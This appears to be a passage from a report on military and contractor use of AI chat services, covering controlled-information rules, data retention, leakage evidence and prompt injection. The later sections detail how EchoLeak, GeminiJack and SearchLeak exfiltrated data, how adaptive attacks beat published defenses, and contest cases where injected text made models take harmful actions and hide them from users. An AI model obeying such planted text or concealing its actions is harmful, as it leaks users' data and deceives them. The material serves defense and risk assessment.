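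The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the office's staffing needs, but it has not always acted quickly on recommendations it agreed with. In August 2024, the department promised GAO that it would code the work roles of its AI workforce by September 2026. A year later, GAO had received no further information.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them. A unit writing its own contract therefore has to ask around to learn which testing requirements or data rights worked in earlier ones.

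### How Britain divides the responsibility

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began to replace Pentagon-style accreditation with an approach it calls Secure by Design, in which the people who run a program remain responsible for its security risk throughout the system's life. The ministry's AI directive, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, requires its main parts to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and bases the level of review on the risk of the intended use.

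The British arrangement suits a product that changes every month because responsibility continues after the approval is signed. It also covers a tool's purpose early on, which Congress gave the Pentagon until 2027 to build into its assessments. Its weakness is that the people who answer for the risk also want the system, and a busy program leader may judge it generously. In the American process, testers from outside the program at least check a product before it reaches users, and other units can reuse the result. Neither government has published evidence of how often its rules stop an unsafe AI tool, so this comparison covers only their design.

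### When the user works for a contractor

Companies that work for the Pentagon hold CUI on their own computers, where a different set of rules applies. A contract clause in the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect this information according to NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. The Pentagon checks that companies comply through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program.

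That check is weaker than planned because on 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have brought in outside assessors from 10 November. Companies with CUI now assess themselves every three years and affirm their compliance annually, and the government carries out selected assessments itself. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that the contract clause, the NIST requirements and the duty to report cyber incidents all remain in force.

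The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the pause in September, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that a check shows only where a company stands at one moment, according to Harper. More than half of over 1,100 responses from industry favored the pause. The assessors, who lose business because of it, asked how anyone would now prove that companies follow the rules. Both sides have a point, but a self-assessment also shows only where a company stands at one moment, and it is less independent than an assessor's check. By late October the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

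If an engineer at a subcontractor pastes part of a controlled maintenance procedure into a free chatbot to simplify its wording, the chatbot, which is a cloud service, is processing CUI. According to Department of Defense slides, such a service must have FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or higher, or meet equivalent requirements. Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* explains that equivalence requires a third-party assessment confirming that the service meets all the Moderate controls. A free consumer account will almost never qualify.

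The engineer has also moved the text outside the systems that the company declared. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that a bidder must identify every system that will handle CUI under the contract, and may not use any others for it. Encrypting the text doesn't avoid this rule, because encrypted CUI is still CUI. If the company affirms each year that it meets the requirements, it may face a claim under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for government money. One employee's lapse is unlikely to be enough for that, but the risk is much greater if the company knows its engineers do this every week and signs anyway.

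A paid company account can create the same problem even if no one pastes anything. If Microsoft's Copilot assistant can open a document library that contains CUI, it falls within the scope of an assessment, according to Coalfire Federal's *AI and CUI*. Assessors trace where a prompt goes, what the model can reach and where its output ends up. Coalfire Federal sells help with these assessments, but *AI and Federal Data Management*, guidance from the university project AI4RA, also treats cloud AI services that handle CUI as within the scope of CMMC.

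A Pentagon cloud service needs at least IL4 authorization to handle CUI that a soldier enters, but a commercial service needs only FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent to handle the same CUI from a contractor. A contractor's approved chatbot is therefore not automatically fit for a soldier to use. However, the 2026 act's ban on DeepSeek and other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea applies to military staff and, in WilmerHale's reading, to contractors too.

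These rules don't help an engineer who doesn't recognize CUI. Contractors told the Pentagon this summer that its offices mark CUI inconsistently, and asked for mandatory marking, down to individual portions of a document. An engineer who opens an unmarked controlled drawing has little reason to think it shouldn't go into the chatbot.

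## Keeping sensitive information out of chat services

An engineer can paste the contents of a controlled drawing into a chatbot without recognizing that it is controlled, and a sergeant in a hurry can do so knowingly. Suppose the sergeant asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph of a readiness report that lists a battalion's vehicles that lack parts. The paragraph is controlled unclassified information (CUI). Who can read it afterwards, and for how long, depends mostly on whether the sergeant used a personal account, an employer-paid account, or GenAI.mil.

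### Where the paragraph goes

The paragraph starts on the sergeant's device. Administrators and monitoring software may be able to see it on a government computer. The office's staff can't see it on a personal phone, but the phone's other apps and automatic backups may copy it.

Encryption protects a message to a chat service while it crosses the network. The operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi can tell that a phone is connected to ChatGPT, and roughly how much it is sending, but can't read the text. An office proxy can read the text only if administrators have configured it to decrypt traffic. Encryption doesn't hide the message from the provider, which has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

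Where OpenAI stores the text that users enter into ChatGPT depends on the type of account. It keeps consumers' entries on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and around the world. Some business customers can choose among ten storage locations, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure, according to the company's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

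Most services then save the paragraph in a chat history. The retention periods below are for personal accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, all current in late 2026.

| Account | How long the provider keeps a chat | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
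| Gemini, personal | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read it, even if the user deletes it |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged as a violation, up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as the employer chooses | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| Claude's strongest models, company account | At least 30 days | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
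| GenAI.mil | Keeps histories, but OpenAI's announcement gives no period | None announced |

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the files uploaded to it. If the sergeant uploaded the whole report and ChatGPT saved it to the account's library, the file stays there until someone deletes it separately. A court can also override the normal deletion schedule, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had already deleted, as part of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. OpenAI told customers that the order did not change whether it trained on their chats.

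Terms for companies change too. Some of Anthropic's business customers used to have "zero data retention", under which Anthropic did not store their prompts. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Some customers can get a temporary exemption, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. A company that chose Claude because its prompts were not stored therefore has to decide again before it turns on the newer models.

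### Who can read it

Anyone with the password or the unlocked phone can read the sergeant's chats on a personal account. An employer normally can't see them. But if the sergeant registered with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy*. A security officer looking for unapproved use could ask about this.

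On a company account, the employer can usually read the chat history. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a change by OpenAI on 28 May 2026 that lets workspace administrators view, export and delete users' conversations. Before that, the terms said only the users could view them. In the small-business version of ChatGPT, colleagues don't see each other's chats, but the workspace owner can export a member's data where that option is available, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

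Some of the provider's staff can also read chats. OpenAI allows this on consumer accounts to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access. Google has human reviewers read a sample of Gemini chats, and disconnects each chat from the user's account before passing it to an outside company. This removes the user's name from the record but leaves in any battalion name the user typed.

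Turning off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting stops Google from using future chats to improve its models. Google then keeps the chats for 72 hours and may still use reviewers for safety. But if the user sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of chats and may keep them for three years. A sergeant who reports a bad summary could hand over the paragraph that the setting was meant to protect.

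By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the chats it retains from business customers' use of its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a chat if, for example, an automated system flags it as potentially harmful, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Military text may be more likely than most to be flagged, because a harmless paragraph about ammunition can resemble a request for help with weapons.

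Subcontractors add to the number of people who may see a prompt. OpenAI's service providers include hosting companies, customer support firms, and others that label data or help with safety. They work under confidentiality agreements, but military users have no list of their employees. In its announcement about GenAI.mil, OpenAI does not explain whether government administrators, contractors, or its own engineers can read prompts there. A unit should ask the portal's managers.

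Finally, the sergeant can expose the paragraph through a shared link, which opens a copy of the conversation. Anyone who has a link from a personal ChatGPT account can open it, while a ChatGPT Business link opens only for members of the same workspace. Enterprise customers can turn sharing off for everyone, but Business administrators can't. Shared personal chats can also reach more people than users expect. In summer 2025, Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had ticked a box to make them discoverable, and OpenAI then removed the option.

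### What "leakage" can mean

People use "leakage" for three different events. The provider can hold text it shouldn't have, an outsider can obtain that text, or a later model can repeat it to another user. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Chat providers store the text users enter, as their own terms describe. For controlled unclassified information (CUI), that storage is already a violation, even if nobody reads the text. In *Large Language Models*, an article on military legal work, Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda explains that Pentagon rules require staff to handle CUI only on the department's own systems or approved contractor systems.

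There is good evidence that outsiders sometimes obtain chats. In January 2025, researchers found an unprotected DeepSeek database that exposed more than a million records, including users' prompts. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Neither incident is known to have exposed military information. Stolen passwords are probably a more common danger. Someone who has a user's password can read the whole chat history, which can reveal more than any single prompt in it.

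The evidence is weakest for the risk that a later model will repeat a user's paragraph, but this can happen. Training adjusts a model to predict its training text better, and sometimes the model becomes able to reproduce passages word for word. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered more than 600 such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some appeared in only one training document.

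Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data. They asked it to repeat one word forever, and at some point it stopped and began to print other text, some of it memorized. For about $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. OpenAI's measures to keep the model from reciting its training data had therefore hidden the memorized text without removing it.

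These experiments recovered text that developers had collected, largely from the web, not the prompts of chatbot users. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that larger models memorize more and that models are more likely to memorize passages that occur many times in the training data. The sergeant's paragraph would probably occur once. To extract it, someone would also have to ask the right question and recognize the answer as genuine.

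No public case seems to prove that a chatbot trained on one user's confidential prompt and then revealed it to another user. According to press reports, an Amazon lawyer warned colleagues in January 2023 about ChatGPT answers that closely resembled internal material. But ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, so employees' prompts are an unlikely source. DeLaCerda's description of the risk as "theoretically possible" seems fair.

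The risk still deserves attention because training on sensitive data is hard to undo. Anthropic states that even after users turn off training, their data remains in models already trained on it. OpenAI tries to remove personal identifiers from training sets, but a list of broken vehicles contains none. A model might also learn which vehicles are broken without memorizing the wording of the list, and a search for exact copies would miss that.

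Whether a company trains on chats depends on the account. OpenAI and Google may train on personal chats unless the user changes a setting, while Anthropic does so if the user allows it. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and has made a similar commitment for GenAI.mil.

A sergeant who pastes a sensitive paragraph into a personal account has given it to a company that isn't allowed to hold it, even after opting out of training. The reassurance staff hear most often is that the company doesn't train on their data, but training is the risk with the weakest evidence.

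### Samsung, CISA and a Pennsylvania bank

In the best-known cases, an organization's text reached a provider that should not have had it, but the text is not known to have gone any further.

Samsung's semiconductor division began allowing ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, South Korean media reported three incidents there. One engineer had pasted in faulty source code to find a fix, and another had pasted code for identifying defective equipment and asked the chatbot to improve it. A third employee had turned a recorded meeting into text and asked ChatGPT for minutes. Public accounts include little about how the company noticed.

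Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, about 170 English words. That limit would have stopped someone from pasting in a whole program or transcript, but the sergeant's paragraph would have fit. In May 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. It told staff in a memo that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve and delete.

The second case involved Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks. He uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in early August 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT*. The documents were marked "for official use only", an older label that CUI was meant to replace. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department,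 blocked ChatGPT for its other staff, but CISA's chief information officer had given him special permission.

Automated sensors flagged the uploads several times, and DHS began an internal review. The files were not classified, according to ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. A CISA spokesperson said Gottumukkala had used the tool with DHS controls in place and that the use was "short-term and limited". Politico made the matter public on 27 January 2026.

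Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then wrote to Gottumukkala to ask for a list of the documents and the findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. On 26 February, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. A DHS official praised his work, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the uploads may not have been the reason.

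The sensors worked, but they raised alarms when the files were already leaving. The exception also made the block ineffective. Senior officials are more likely than junior ones both to get such exceptions and to handle sensitive documents.

The bank case had the clearest legal consequences. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, in Pennsylvania, found that customer names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth and other information had gone into an unauthorized AI application, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that its parent company, CB Financial Services, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The filing does not name the tool, give the number of customers or explain how the bank noticed.

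Two days after the discovery, the parent company judged the incident "material", meaning important enough to investors that it had to report it. It did so because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, although it expected no material effect on its finances. It filed the report on 11 May, began notifying customers and brought in outside investigators. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* attributes the incident to one employee and cites the law firm Wilson Sonsini as saying this was the first such report about a company insider's misuse of AI.

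The filing says that customer information "was disclosed", although it doesn't say that anyone outside the AI provider read it. A military unit should likewise treat CUI entered into a public chatbot as disclosed. It has to report and clean up the spill without waiting for proof of harm.

### Why staff paste too much on an approved system

Moving staff to GenAI.mil solves much of the problem of CUI on public services, but staff may still be tempted to paste in too much to get a better answer. DeLaCerda describes how a lawyer can strip out the sensitive facts of a case but gets a less useful draft. The lawyer is then tempted to add a few facts back, and each one adds to the risk.

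The temptation to enter sensitive information varies with the task. A model needs only the structure of a readiness paragraph to shorten it, so a sergeant could replace the vehicle numbers and unit names with placeholders and restore them afterwards. But the model needs the facts to work out which shortage matters most. Telling staff to "remove sensitive details" works for shortening but not for analysis, so it would help to name the tasks that belong on a more secure system.

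Convenience also encourages staff to share sensitive information, because uploading a 40-page file is faster than finding the relevant paragraph. Carl Wearn of the security company Mimecast told ITPro that staff turn to unapproved AI because they are under pressure to move faster. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of top executives were willing to put speed before privacy in many cases. Hegseth's order to start using GenAI.mil immediately probably adds to this pressure.

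An approval can also make people less careful. Users who hear that a portal is "approved for CUI" may remember only that it is approved. One person's CUI may be off limits to another user of the same portal. DeLaCerda notes that on a system cleared for CUI, other staff might still have access to earlier prompts, or see their contents in answers if the system trains on them. Military prosecutors and defense lawyers on the same case belong to the same corps and might share a tool. There is no public evidence that GenAI.mil exposes prompts this way, but a legal office should check before it enters a client's file.

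### Why IL5 does not protect a Secret paragraph

The IL6 services that may hold Secret information run in a separate environment on a classified network, with different people and machines from GenAI.mil, which is IL5.

Administrators at an IL5 service may have passed a background check without holding a Secret clearance. The service's storage, logs and backups are part of an unclassified system, and so is the user's computer. If a user types a Secret sentence, the spill begins on that computer, before GenAI.mil receives anything. The portal then saves copies in the chat history and possibly the logs. Encryption and access controls reduce the chance that an enemy reads those copies, but they don't authorize the system to hold Secret information.

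Staff are unlikely to paste text from a marked Secret document into a commercial chat service, because classified documents are kept on a separate network. More often, someone probably retypes a detail from memory after a briefing, or works from a document whose author forgot to mark it. The text then has no marking for a filter to detect.

### What a filter can and cannot catch

A filter that estimates whether each prompt contains classified information could catch unmarked text. Its value depends on how rare classified prompts are. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, cites a person familiar with how OpenAI's tools are used, who said that most military work is unclassified and routine. Classified prompts are therefore probably rare on an unclassified portal, though no one has published a rate.

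Take an organization with 10,000 users who each send 20 prompts a day, and assume that one prompt in 100,000 contains Secret information:

10,000 × 20 = 200,000 prompts a day
200,000 / 100,000 = 2 Secret prompts a day

Suppose the filter catches 90% of the Secret prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Those figures sound good, but they produce this result:

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms a day
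199,998 × 0.005 ≈ 1,000 false alarms a day

Only about one in 560 of the filter's alarms is real, and the filter still misses one Secret prompt every five days. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 33 hours a day, the work of more than four full-time staff. The reviewers would read a thousand innocent prompts a day, many of them about colleagues, and the file of alarms would become a sensitive collection.

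The ratio of real to false alarms depends on how common Secret prompts are, not on how many prompts users send. If users sent two prompts a day instead of 20, both kinds of alarm would fall by nine tenths. Even if Secret prompts were ten times as common, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real. GenAI.mil had received 57 million prompts by May 2026. If one in 100,000 were Secret, that would be 570 prompts, and this filter would have flagged about 285,000 harmless ones.

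The filter should warn the user before the prompt leaves the computer, as well as sending an alarm to a reviewer. A thousand false warnings a day among 10,000 users is one per person every ten working days, which most people could tolerate. The user also knows where the text came from, which a reviewer usually has to guess. But people who see only false warnings learn to click past them. A specific question, such as "Did any of this come from a classified briefing?", may hold their attention better than a general warning.

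Reviewers can then concentrate on a smaller group of alarms. Suppose a stricter rule looks only for classification markings and the code names of current operations. It might catch 40% of the Secret prompts and wrongly flag one harmless prompt in 10,000. That would give 0.8 true alarms and 20 false ones a day, which one person can check in under an hour. This rule would miss most of the sentences that people retype from memory, so it can't replace the warnings.

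The unit could also apply the broad filter only where Secret information is more likely to appear. If 500 planners send 10,000 prompts a day, including half of the Secret ones, the filter would raise 0.9 true alarms and 50 false ones a day. About one alarm in 57 would be real, ten times the rate for the whole organization. Planners might resent the extra attention, and no reviewer would be watching the people who send the other half of the Secret prompts.

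Sensitive uploads were easier for CISA's sensors to detect than they would be for a filter on GenAI.mil. DHS had blocked ChatGPT for nearly everyone, so any upload to it was unusual, and the files carried a standard marking. On a portal where uploads are normal and the dangerous text is unmarked, a filter would have neither clue.

Checking random prompts won't show how well a prompt filter catches Secret material, because such prompts are too rare. If one prompt in 100,000 is Secret, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. A security officer can instead write invented paragraphs that resemble Secret material and run them through a separate copy of the filter. The tests should include retyped and reworded versions. If the filter catches 45 out of 50, its true catch rate on such text is probably between 78% and 97%. If it catches paragraphs with classification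 markings but misses the reworded ones, it fails on the kind of spill most likely to occur.

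## Letting a model read documents from outside

A filter that checks prompts for Secret text will let through a bidder's brochure or a foreign officer's email, because neither contains anything sensitive. Either one can still cause a leak through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions written into the document, using whatever access the user has.

### How a document becomes an instruction

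Suppose a contracting officer asks a model to check a bid against a list of requirements. The software joins its own standing instructions, the officer's request and the text of the bid into one prompt. Developers train models to give more weight to the user's request than to a document that comes with it. This usually works, but nothing in the design of a model prevents it from following a sentence in the bid as if it were a request.

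In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV has a hidden line telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate could hide the line in white text on a white page, because software extracts white text along with the rest, but would not need to hide it if nobody read the document before the model did.

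The recruiter gets a wrong answer, but three conditions must hold for an attacker to steal data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls them the "lethal trifecta". The system must have access to private data, read text that the attacker controls, and have some way to send information out. If one of these is missing, a hostile document can still distort a summary, but the attacker can't use it to steal emails.

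Staff may confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model past its own safeguards. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use "indirect prompt injection" for instructions contained in outside material such as a document, email or web page. A soldier who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker, uses their own permissions and leaves a name in the log. In an indirect injection, the soldier is the victim of an outsider who exploits their access, and the log records an innocent user asking an ordinary question. Threats of discipline may deter soldiers from jailbreaking, but they have no effect on an outsider who sends in a document containing malicious instructions.

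### Three flaws that vendors repaired

Security researchers found the three flaws in the table below in office assistants from Microsoft and Google, and the vendors repaired them before the researchers published. All three attacks got data out in nearly the same way. A chatbot's answer can include an image, which the user's browser fetches from a web address as soon as the answer appears. If the model writes a stolen sentence into that address, the request delivers the sentence to whoever runs the server.

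| | EchoLeak | GeminiJack | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise |
| Entry | Email from any sender | Shared document, calendar invitation or email | Link to a genuine Microsoft site |
| What the victim does | Asks Copilot a question on a related topic | Runs a routine search | Clicks the link once |
| What the model could reach | Mailbox, files, internal sites, Teams chats | Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other connected sources | Mailbox, calendar, indexed files |
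| Way out | Image request, passed on by a Teams service | Image request to the attacker's server | Image request, passed on by Bing |
| Repair | May 2025 | By November 2025 | By June 2026 |

Microsoft had several defenses against attacks like EchoLeak, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers got past each one. A filter checked incoming email for instructions to the model, so the researchers worded theirs as instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI. Copilot reads only the emails that match a question, so they wrote a long email with sections on common personnel topics, including leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but one of those sites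 belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The researchers also included an instruction never to refer to the email, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot listed.

Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers know, no administrator setting or user behavior could have prevented the attack. Their company sells protection against such attacks, but the steps of the attack support the claim, since the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and the patch was complete in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers were exposed for about four months after Microsoft knew. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), analysts had found no use of the flaw by real attackers.

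GeminiJack was a vulnerability in Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could share a document about budgets with a company and include instructions in it, which Gemini would follow when any employee asked to see the budgets, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. The employee got the budgets as usual, but the model also searched for whatever the attacker had named, such as every document containing the word "confidential". Google confirmed the account given by Noma Security, the company that found the vulnerability.

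Google also separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a tool for building search services, and changed how both work with their indexes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma's research lead told SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't judge whether a differently worded document would still work. Noma published on 8 December 2025, the day before GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini for Government. The press accounts do not mention the government product, so a security officer could ask the portal's managers whether it ever had the flaw and whether it received the repair.

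In the SearchLeak attack, the instruction was in a web address rather than a document. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Microsoft's search page accepted a question as part of its address, and that Copilot treated the question as an instruction. The attacker wrote the instruction, but it arrived where the user's own words normally do, so the case falls between injection and a user's direct request. Microsoft neutralized images in answers only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web (2026).

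Microsoft had closed the route through Teams by May 2025, and a year later Varonis found one through Bing. Both services were on the list of approved sites because Microsoft runs them, and both would fetch a web address supplied by an outsider. Because closing one such relay leaves others open, Varonis recommends checking whether any site on an approved list fetches addresses that users supply.

### Bids, foreign letters and captured papers

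No public case seems to involve a model used by the US military, but the flaws found in civilian systems show what to expect when defense staff give a model documents from outside their offices.

A bidder might hide instructions in a bid to get a better summary. This attack works even if the model has no access to private data and no way to send data out. If the contracting officer loads five bids into one conversation, text in one bid can also change how the model describes the other four. Using a separate conversation for each bid prevents a hostile bid from affecting the other summaries. A person should then compare the summaries, because pasting all five into a new conversation could carry the hostile text along. The officer can also copy each bid into a plain text editor, where white letters and tiny print become visible.

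Email from foreign partners is more dangerous when an assistant can read the whole mailbox. The software retrieves a hostile message when a user's question matches it, as in EchoLeak, without anyone selecting the message. The sender may be a trusted liaison officer whose account someone else has taken over, so a rule against opening email from strangers would not help.

The enemy may have expected its papers to be captured and planted a page that could lead a model to leave out a place name or change a date in translation. Analysts who can't read the language are the most likely to rely on the model, and they can't catch the change by checking the original. A linguist who checks a few randomly chosen pages has some chance of noticing. If the model can also read the unit's own reports, the planted page could cause it to leak them, so the translation should run without that access.

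### Web pages by default on GenAI.mil

Anyone can publish a web page, and an attacker only needs one that the software is likely to retrieve for a common question. It therefore matters whether a model reads the web without being asked.

A defense official complained to DefenseScoop that Gemini on GenAI.mil uses stored web pages by default. The official acknowledged that Google probably selected the pages for authoritative sources and marked citations, but called the default "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The department's earlier tools used collections that staff had put together for a particular purpose. The official thought the average user would not know to look for the setting that turns the web content off.

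A Google representative replied that GenAI.mil retrieves several kinds of material, such as text and images, and linked to a document about how Google curates the index. The representative did not answer DefenseScoop's specific questions or explain why web content was on by default.

The official was worried about wrong answers, but the same setting also affects the risk of prompt injection. A curated collection should be harder to poison than the live web, and an attacker can't adjust a stored page from hour to hour. But a stored copy can keep hostile text after the site's owner has removed it. There is no public sign that this has happened on GenAI.mil, and the default may have changed since 2025. A unit can check the current setting and turn web content off for work that depends on its own documents.

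### How often attacks succeed

Developers often test a defense by replaying known attacks. This makes the defense look stronger than it is, because they may have built it with those attacks in mind, while a real attacker rewords the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Depending on the defense, they used mathematical optimization, a model trained to write attacks, a program that searched through variations, or a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

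Two of the defenses change only the wording of the prompt. One marks off the outside text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after it. With these defenses, the success rate of a standard set of attacks was as low as 1%, but the search program's was above 95%. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist injection, the standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search program 96%.

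Filters that scan incoming text did little better. The search program beat three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts resembled a routine office rule, such as a requirement to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A filter strict enough to stop these would also stop many harmless documents, just as a filter for Secret prompts raises far more false alarms than real ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

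These tests favor the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and in some cases could see the filter's confidence score after every try. Someone who plants a paper for enemy troops to capture learns nothing about how the troops' model responded. The rates show that a defense can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails in an office.

A later contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, gives a better idea of how models compare. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Each scenario gave the model an ordinary task and let the contestant insert text at one point in the material it read. An attempt generally counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. In one scenario, a user asked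 for urgent emails, and text in a fake marketing message got the model to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Their attempts worked 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Contestants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model continued at a roughly steady pace. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for an attack with a single message, because contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The rates also include many clumsy early attempts, so a skilled attacker with the same knowledge might do better than the average.

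Dziemian and colleagues then tried successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. For the analyst with captured papers, a translation by another model is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because text that fools one model may well fool another.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Gray Swan repeated the contest several times through August 2026, with help from British and American government institutes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic reported in June that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection test, and its Opus 5 then did better. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, according to the news site The Decoder. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, no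 attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. The scenarios also tested Anthropic's own software, and a military portal may connect the same model to different tools.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed directly into the chat but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Results also depend on the strength of the attacker. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two automated attack methods found nothing that worked on the leading models, although OpenAI's internal attack program reportedly succeeds against such models. An officer who hears that a tool passed an injection test should therefore ask who the attackers were, how many tries they had,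 and whether they could adapt their attacks.

### What a small chance adds up to

Suppose a hostile document has a 1% chance of working on the unit's model. The chance that it fails is 99%. If 100 hostile documents arrive and each one succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
1 − 0.37 = 0.63

If each hostile document has an independent 1% chance of a successful attack, an office whose model reads 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance is the same if those 100 are mixed into 10,000 documents that are otherwise harmless.

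A better model lowers the risk considerably. If attackers given 15 independent tries succeed against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, each try has about a 0.13% chance of success, and 100 hostile documents have about a 13% chance of at least one success. That is still too high for a system that could expose a mailbox.

Assuming that attempts are independent usually overestimates the total chance of success, because some tasks resist every attempt. When Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after only 20 tries. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. The formula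 is therefore reasonable as a warning but does not predict the risk well, and what the model is connected to can matter as much as which model it is.

An attacker who emails a unit every week and sees from the replies how its assistant handles the messages can learn from each failure and improve the wording, so the hundredth email may be much more dangerous than the first.

### Whether anyone can fix the flaw

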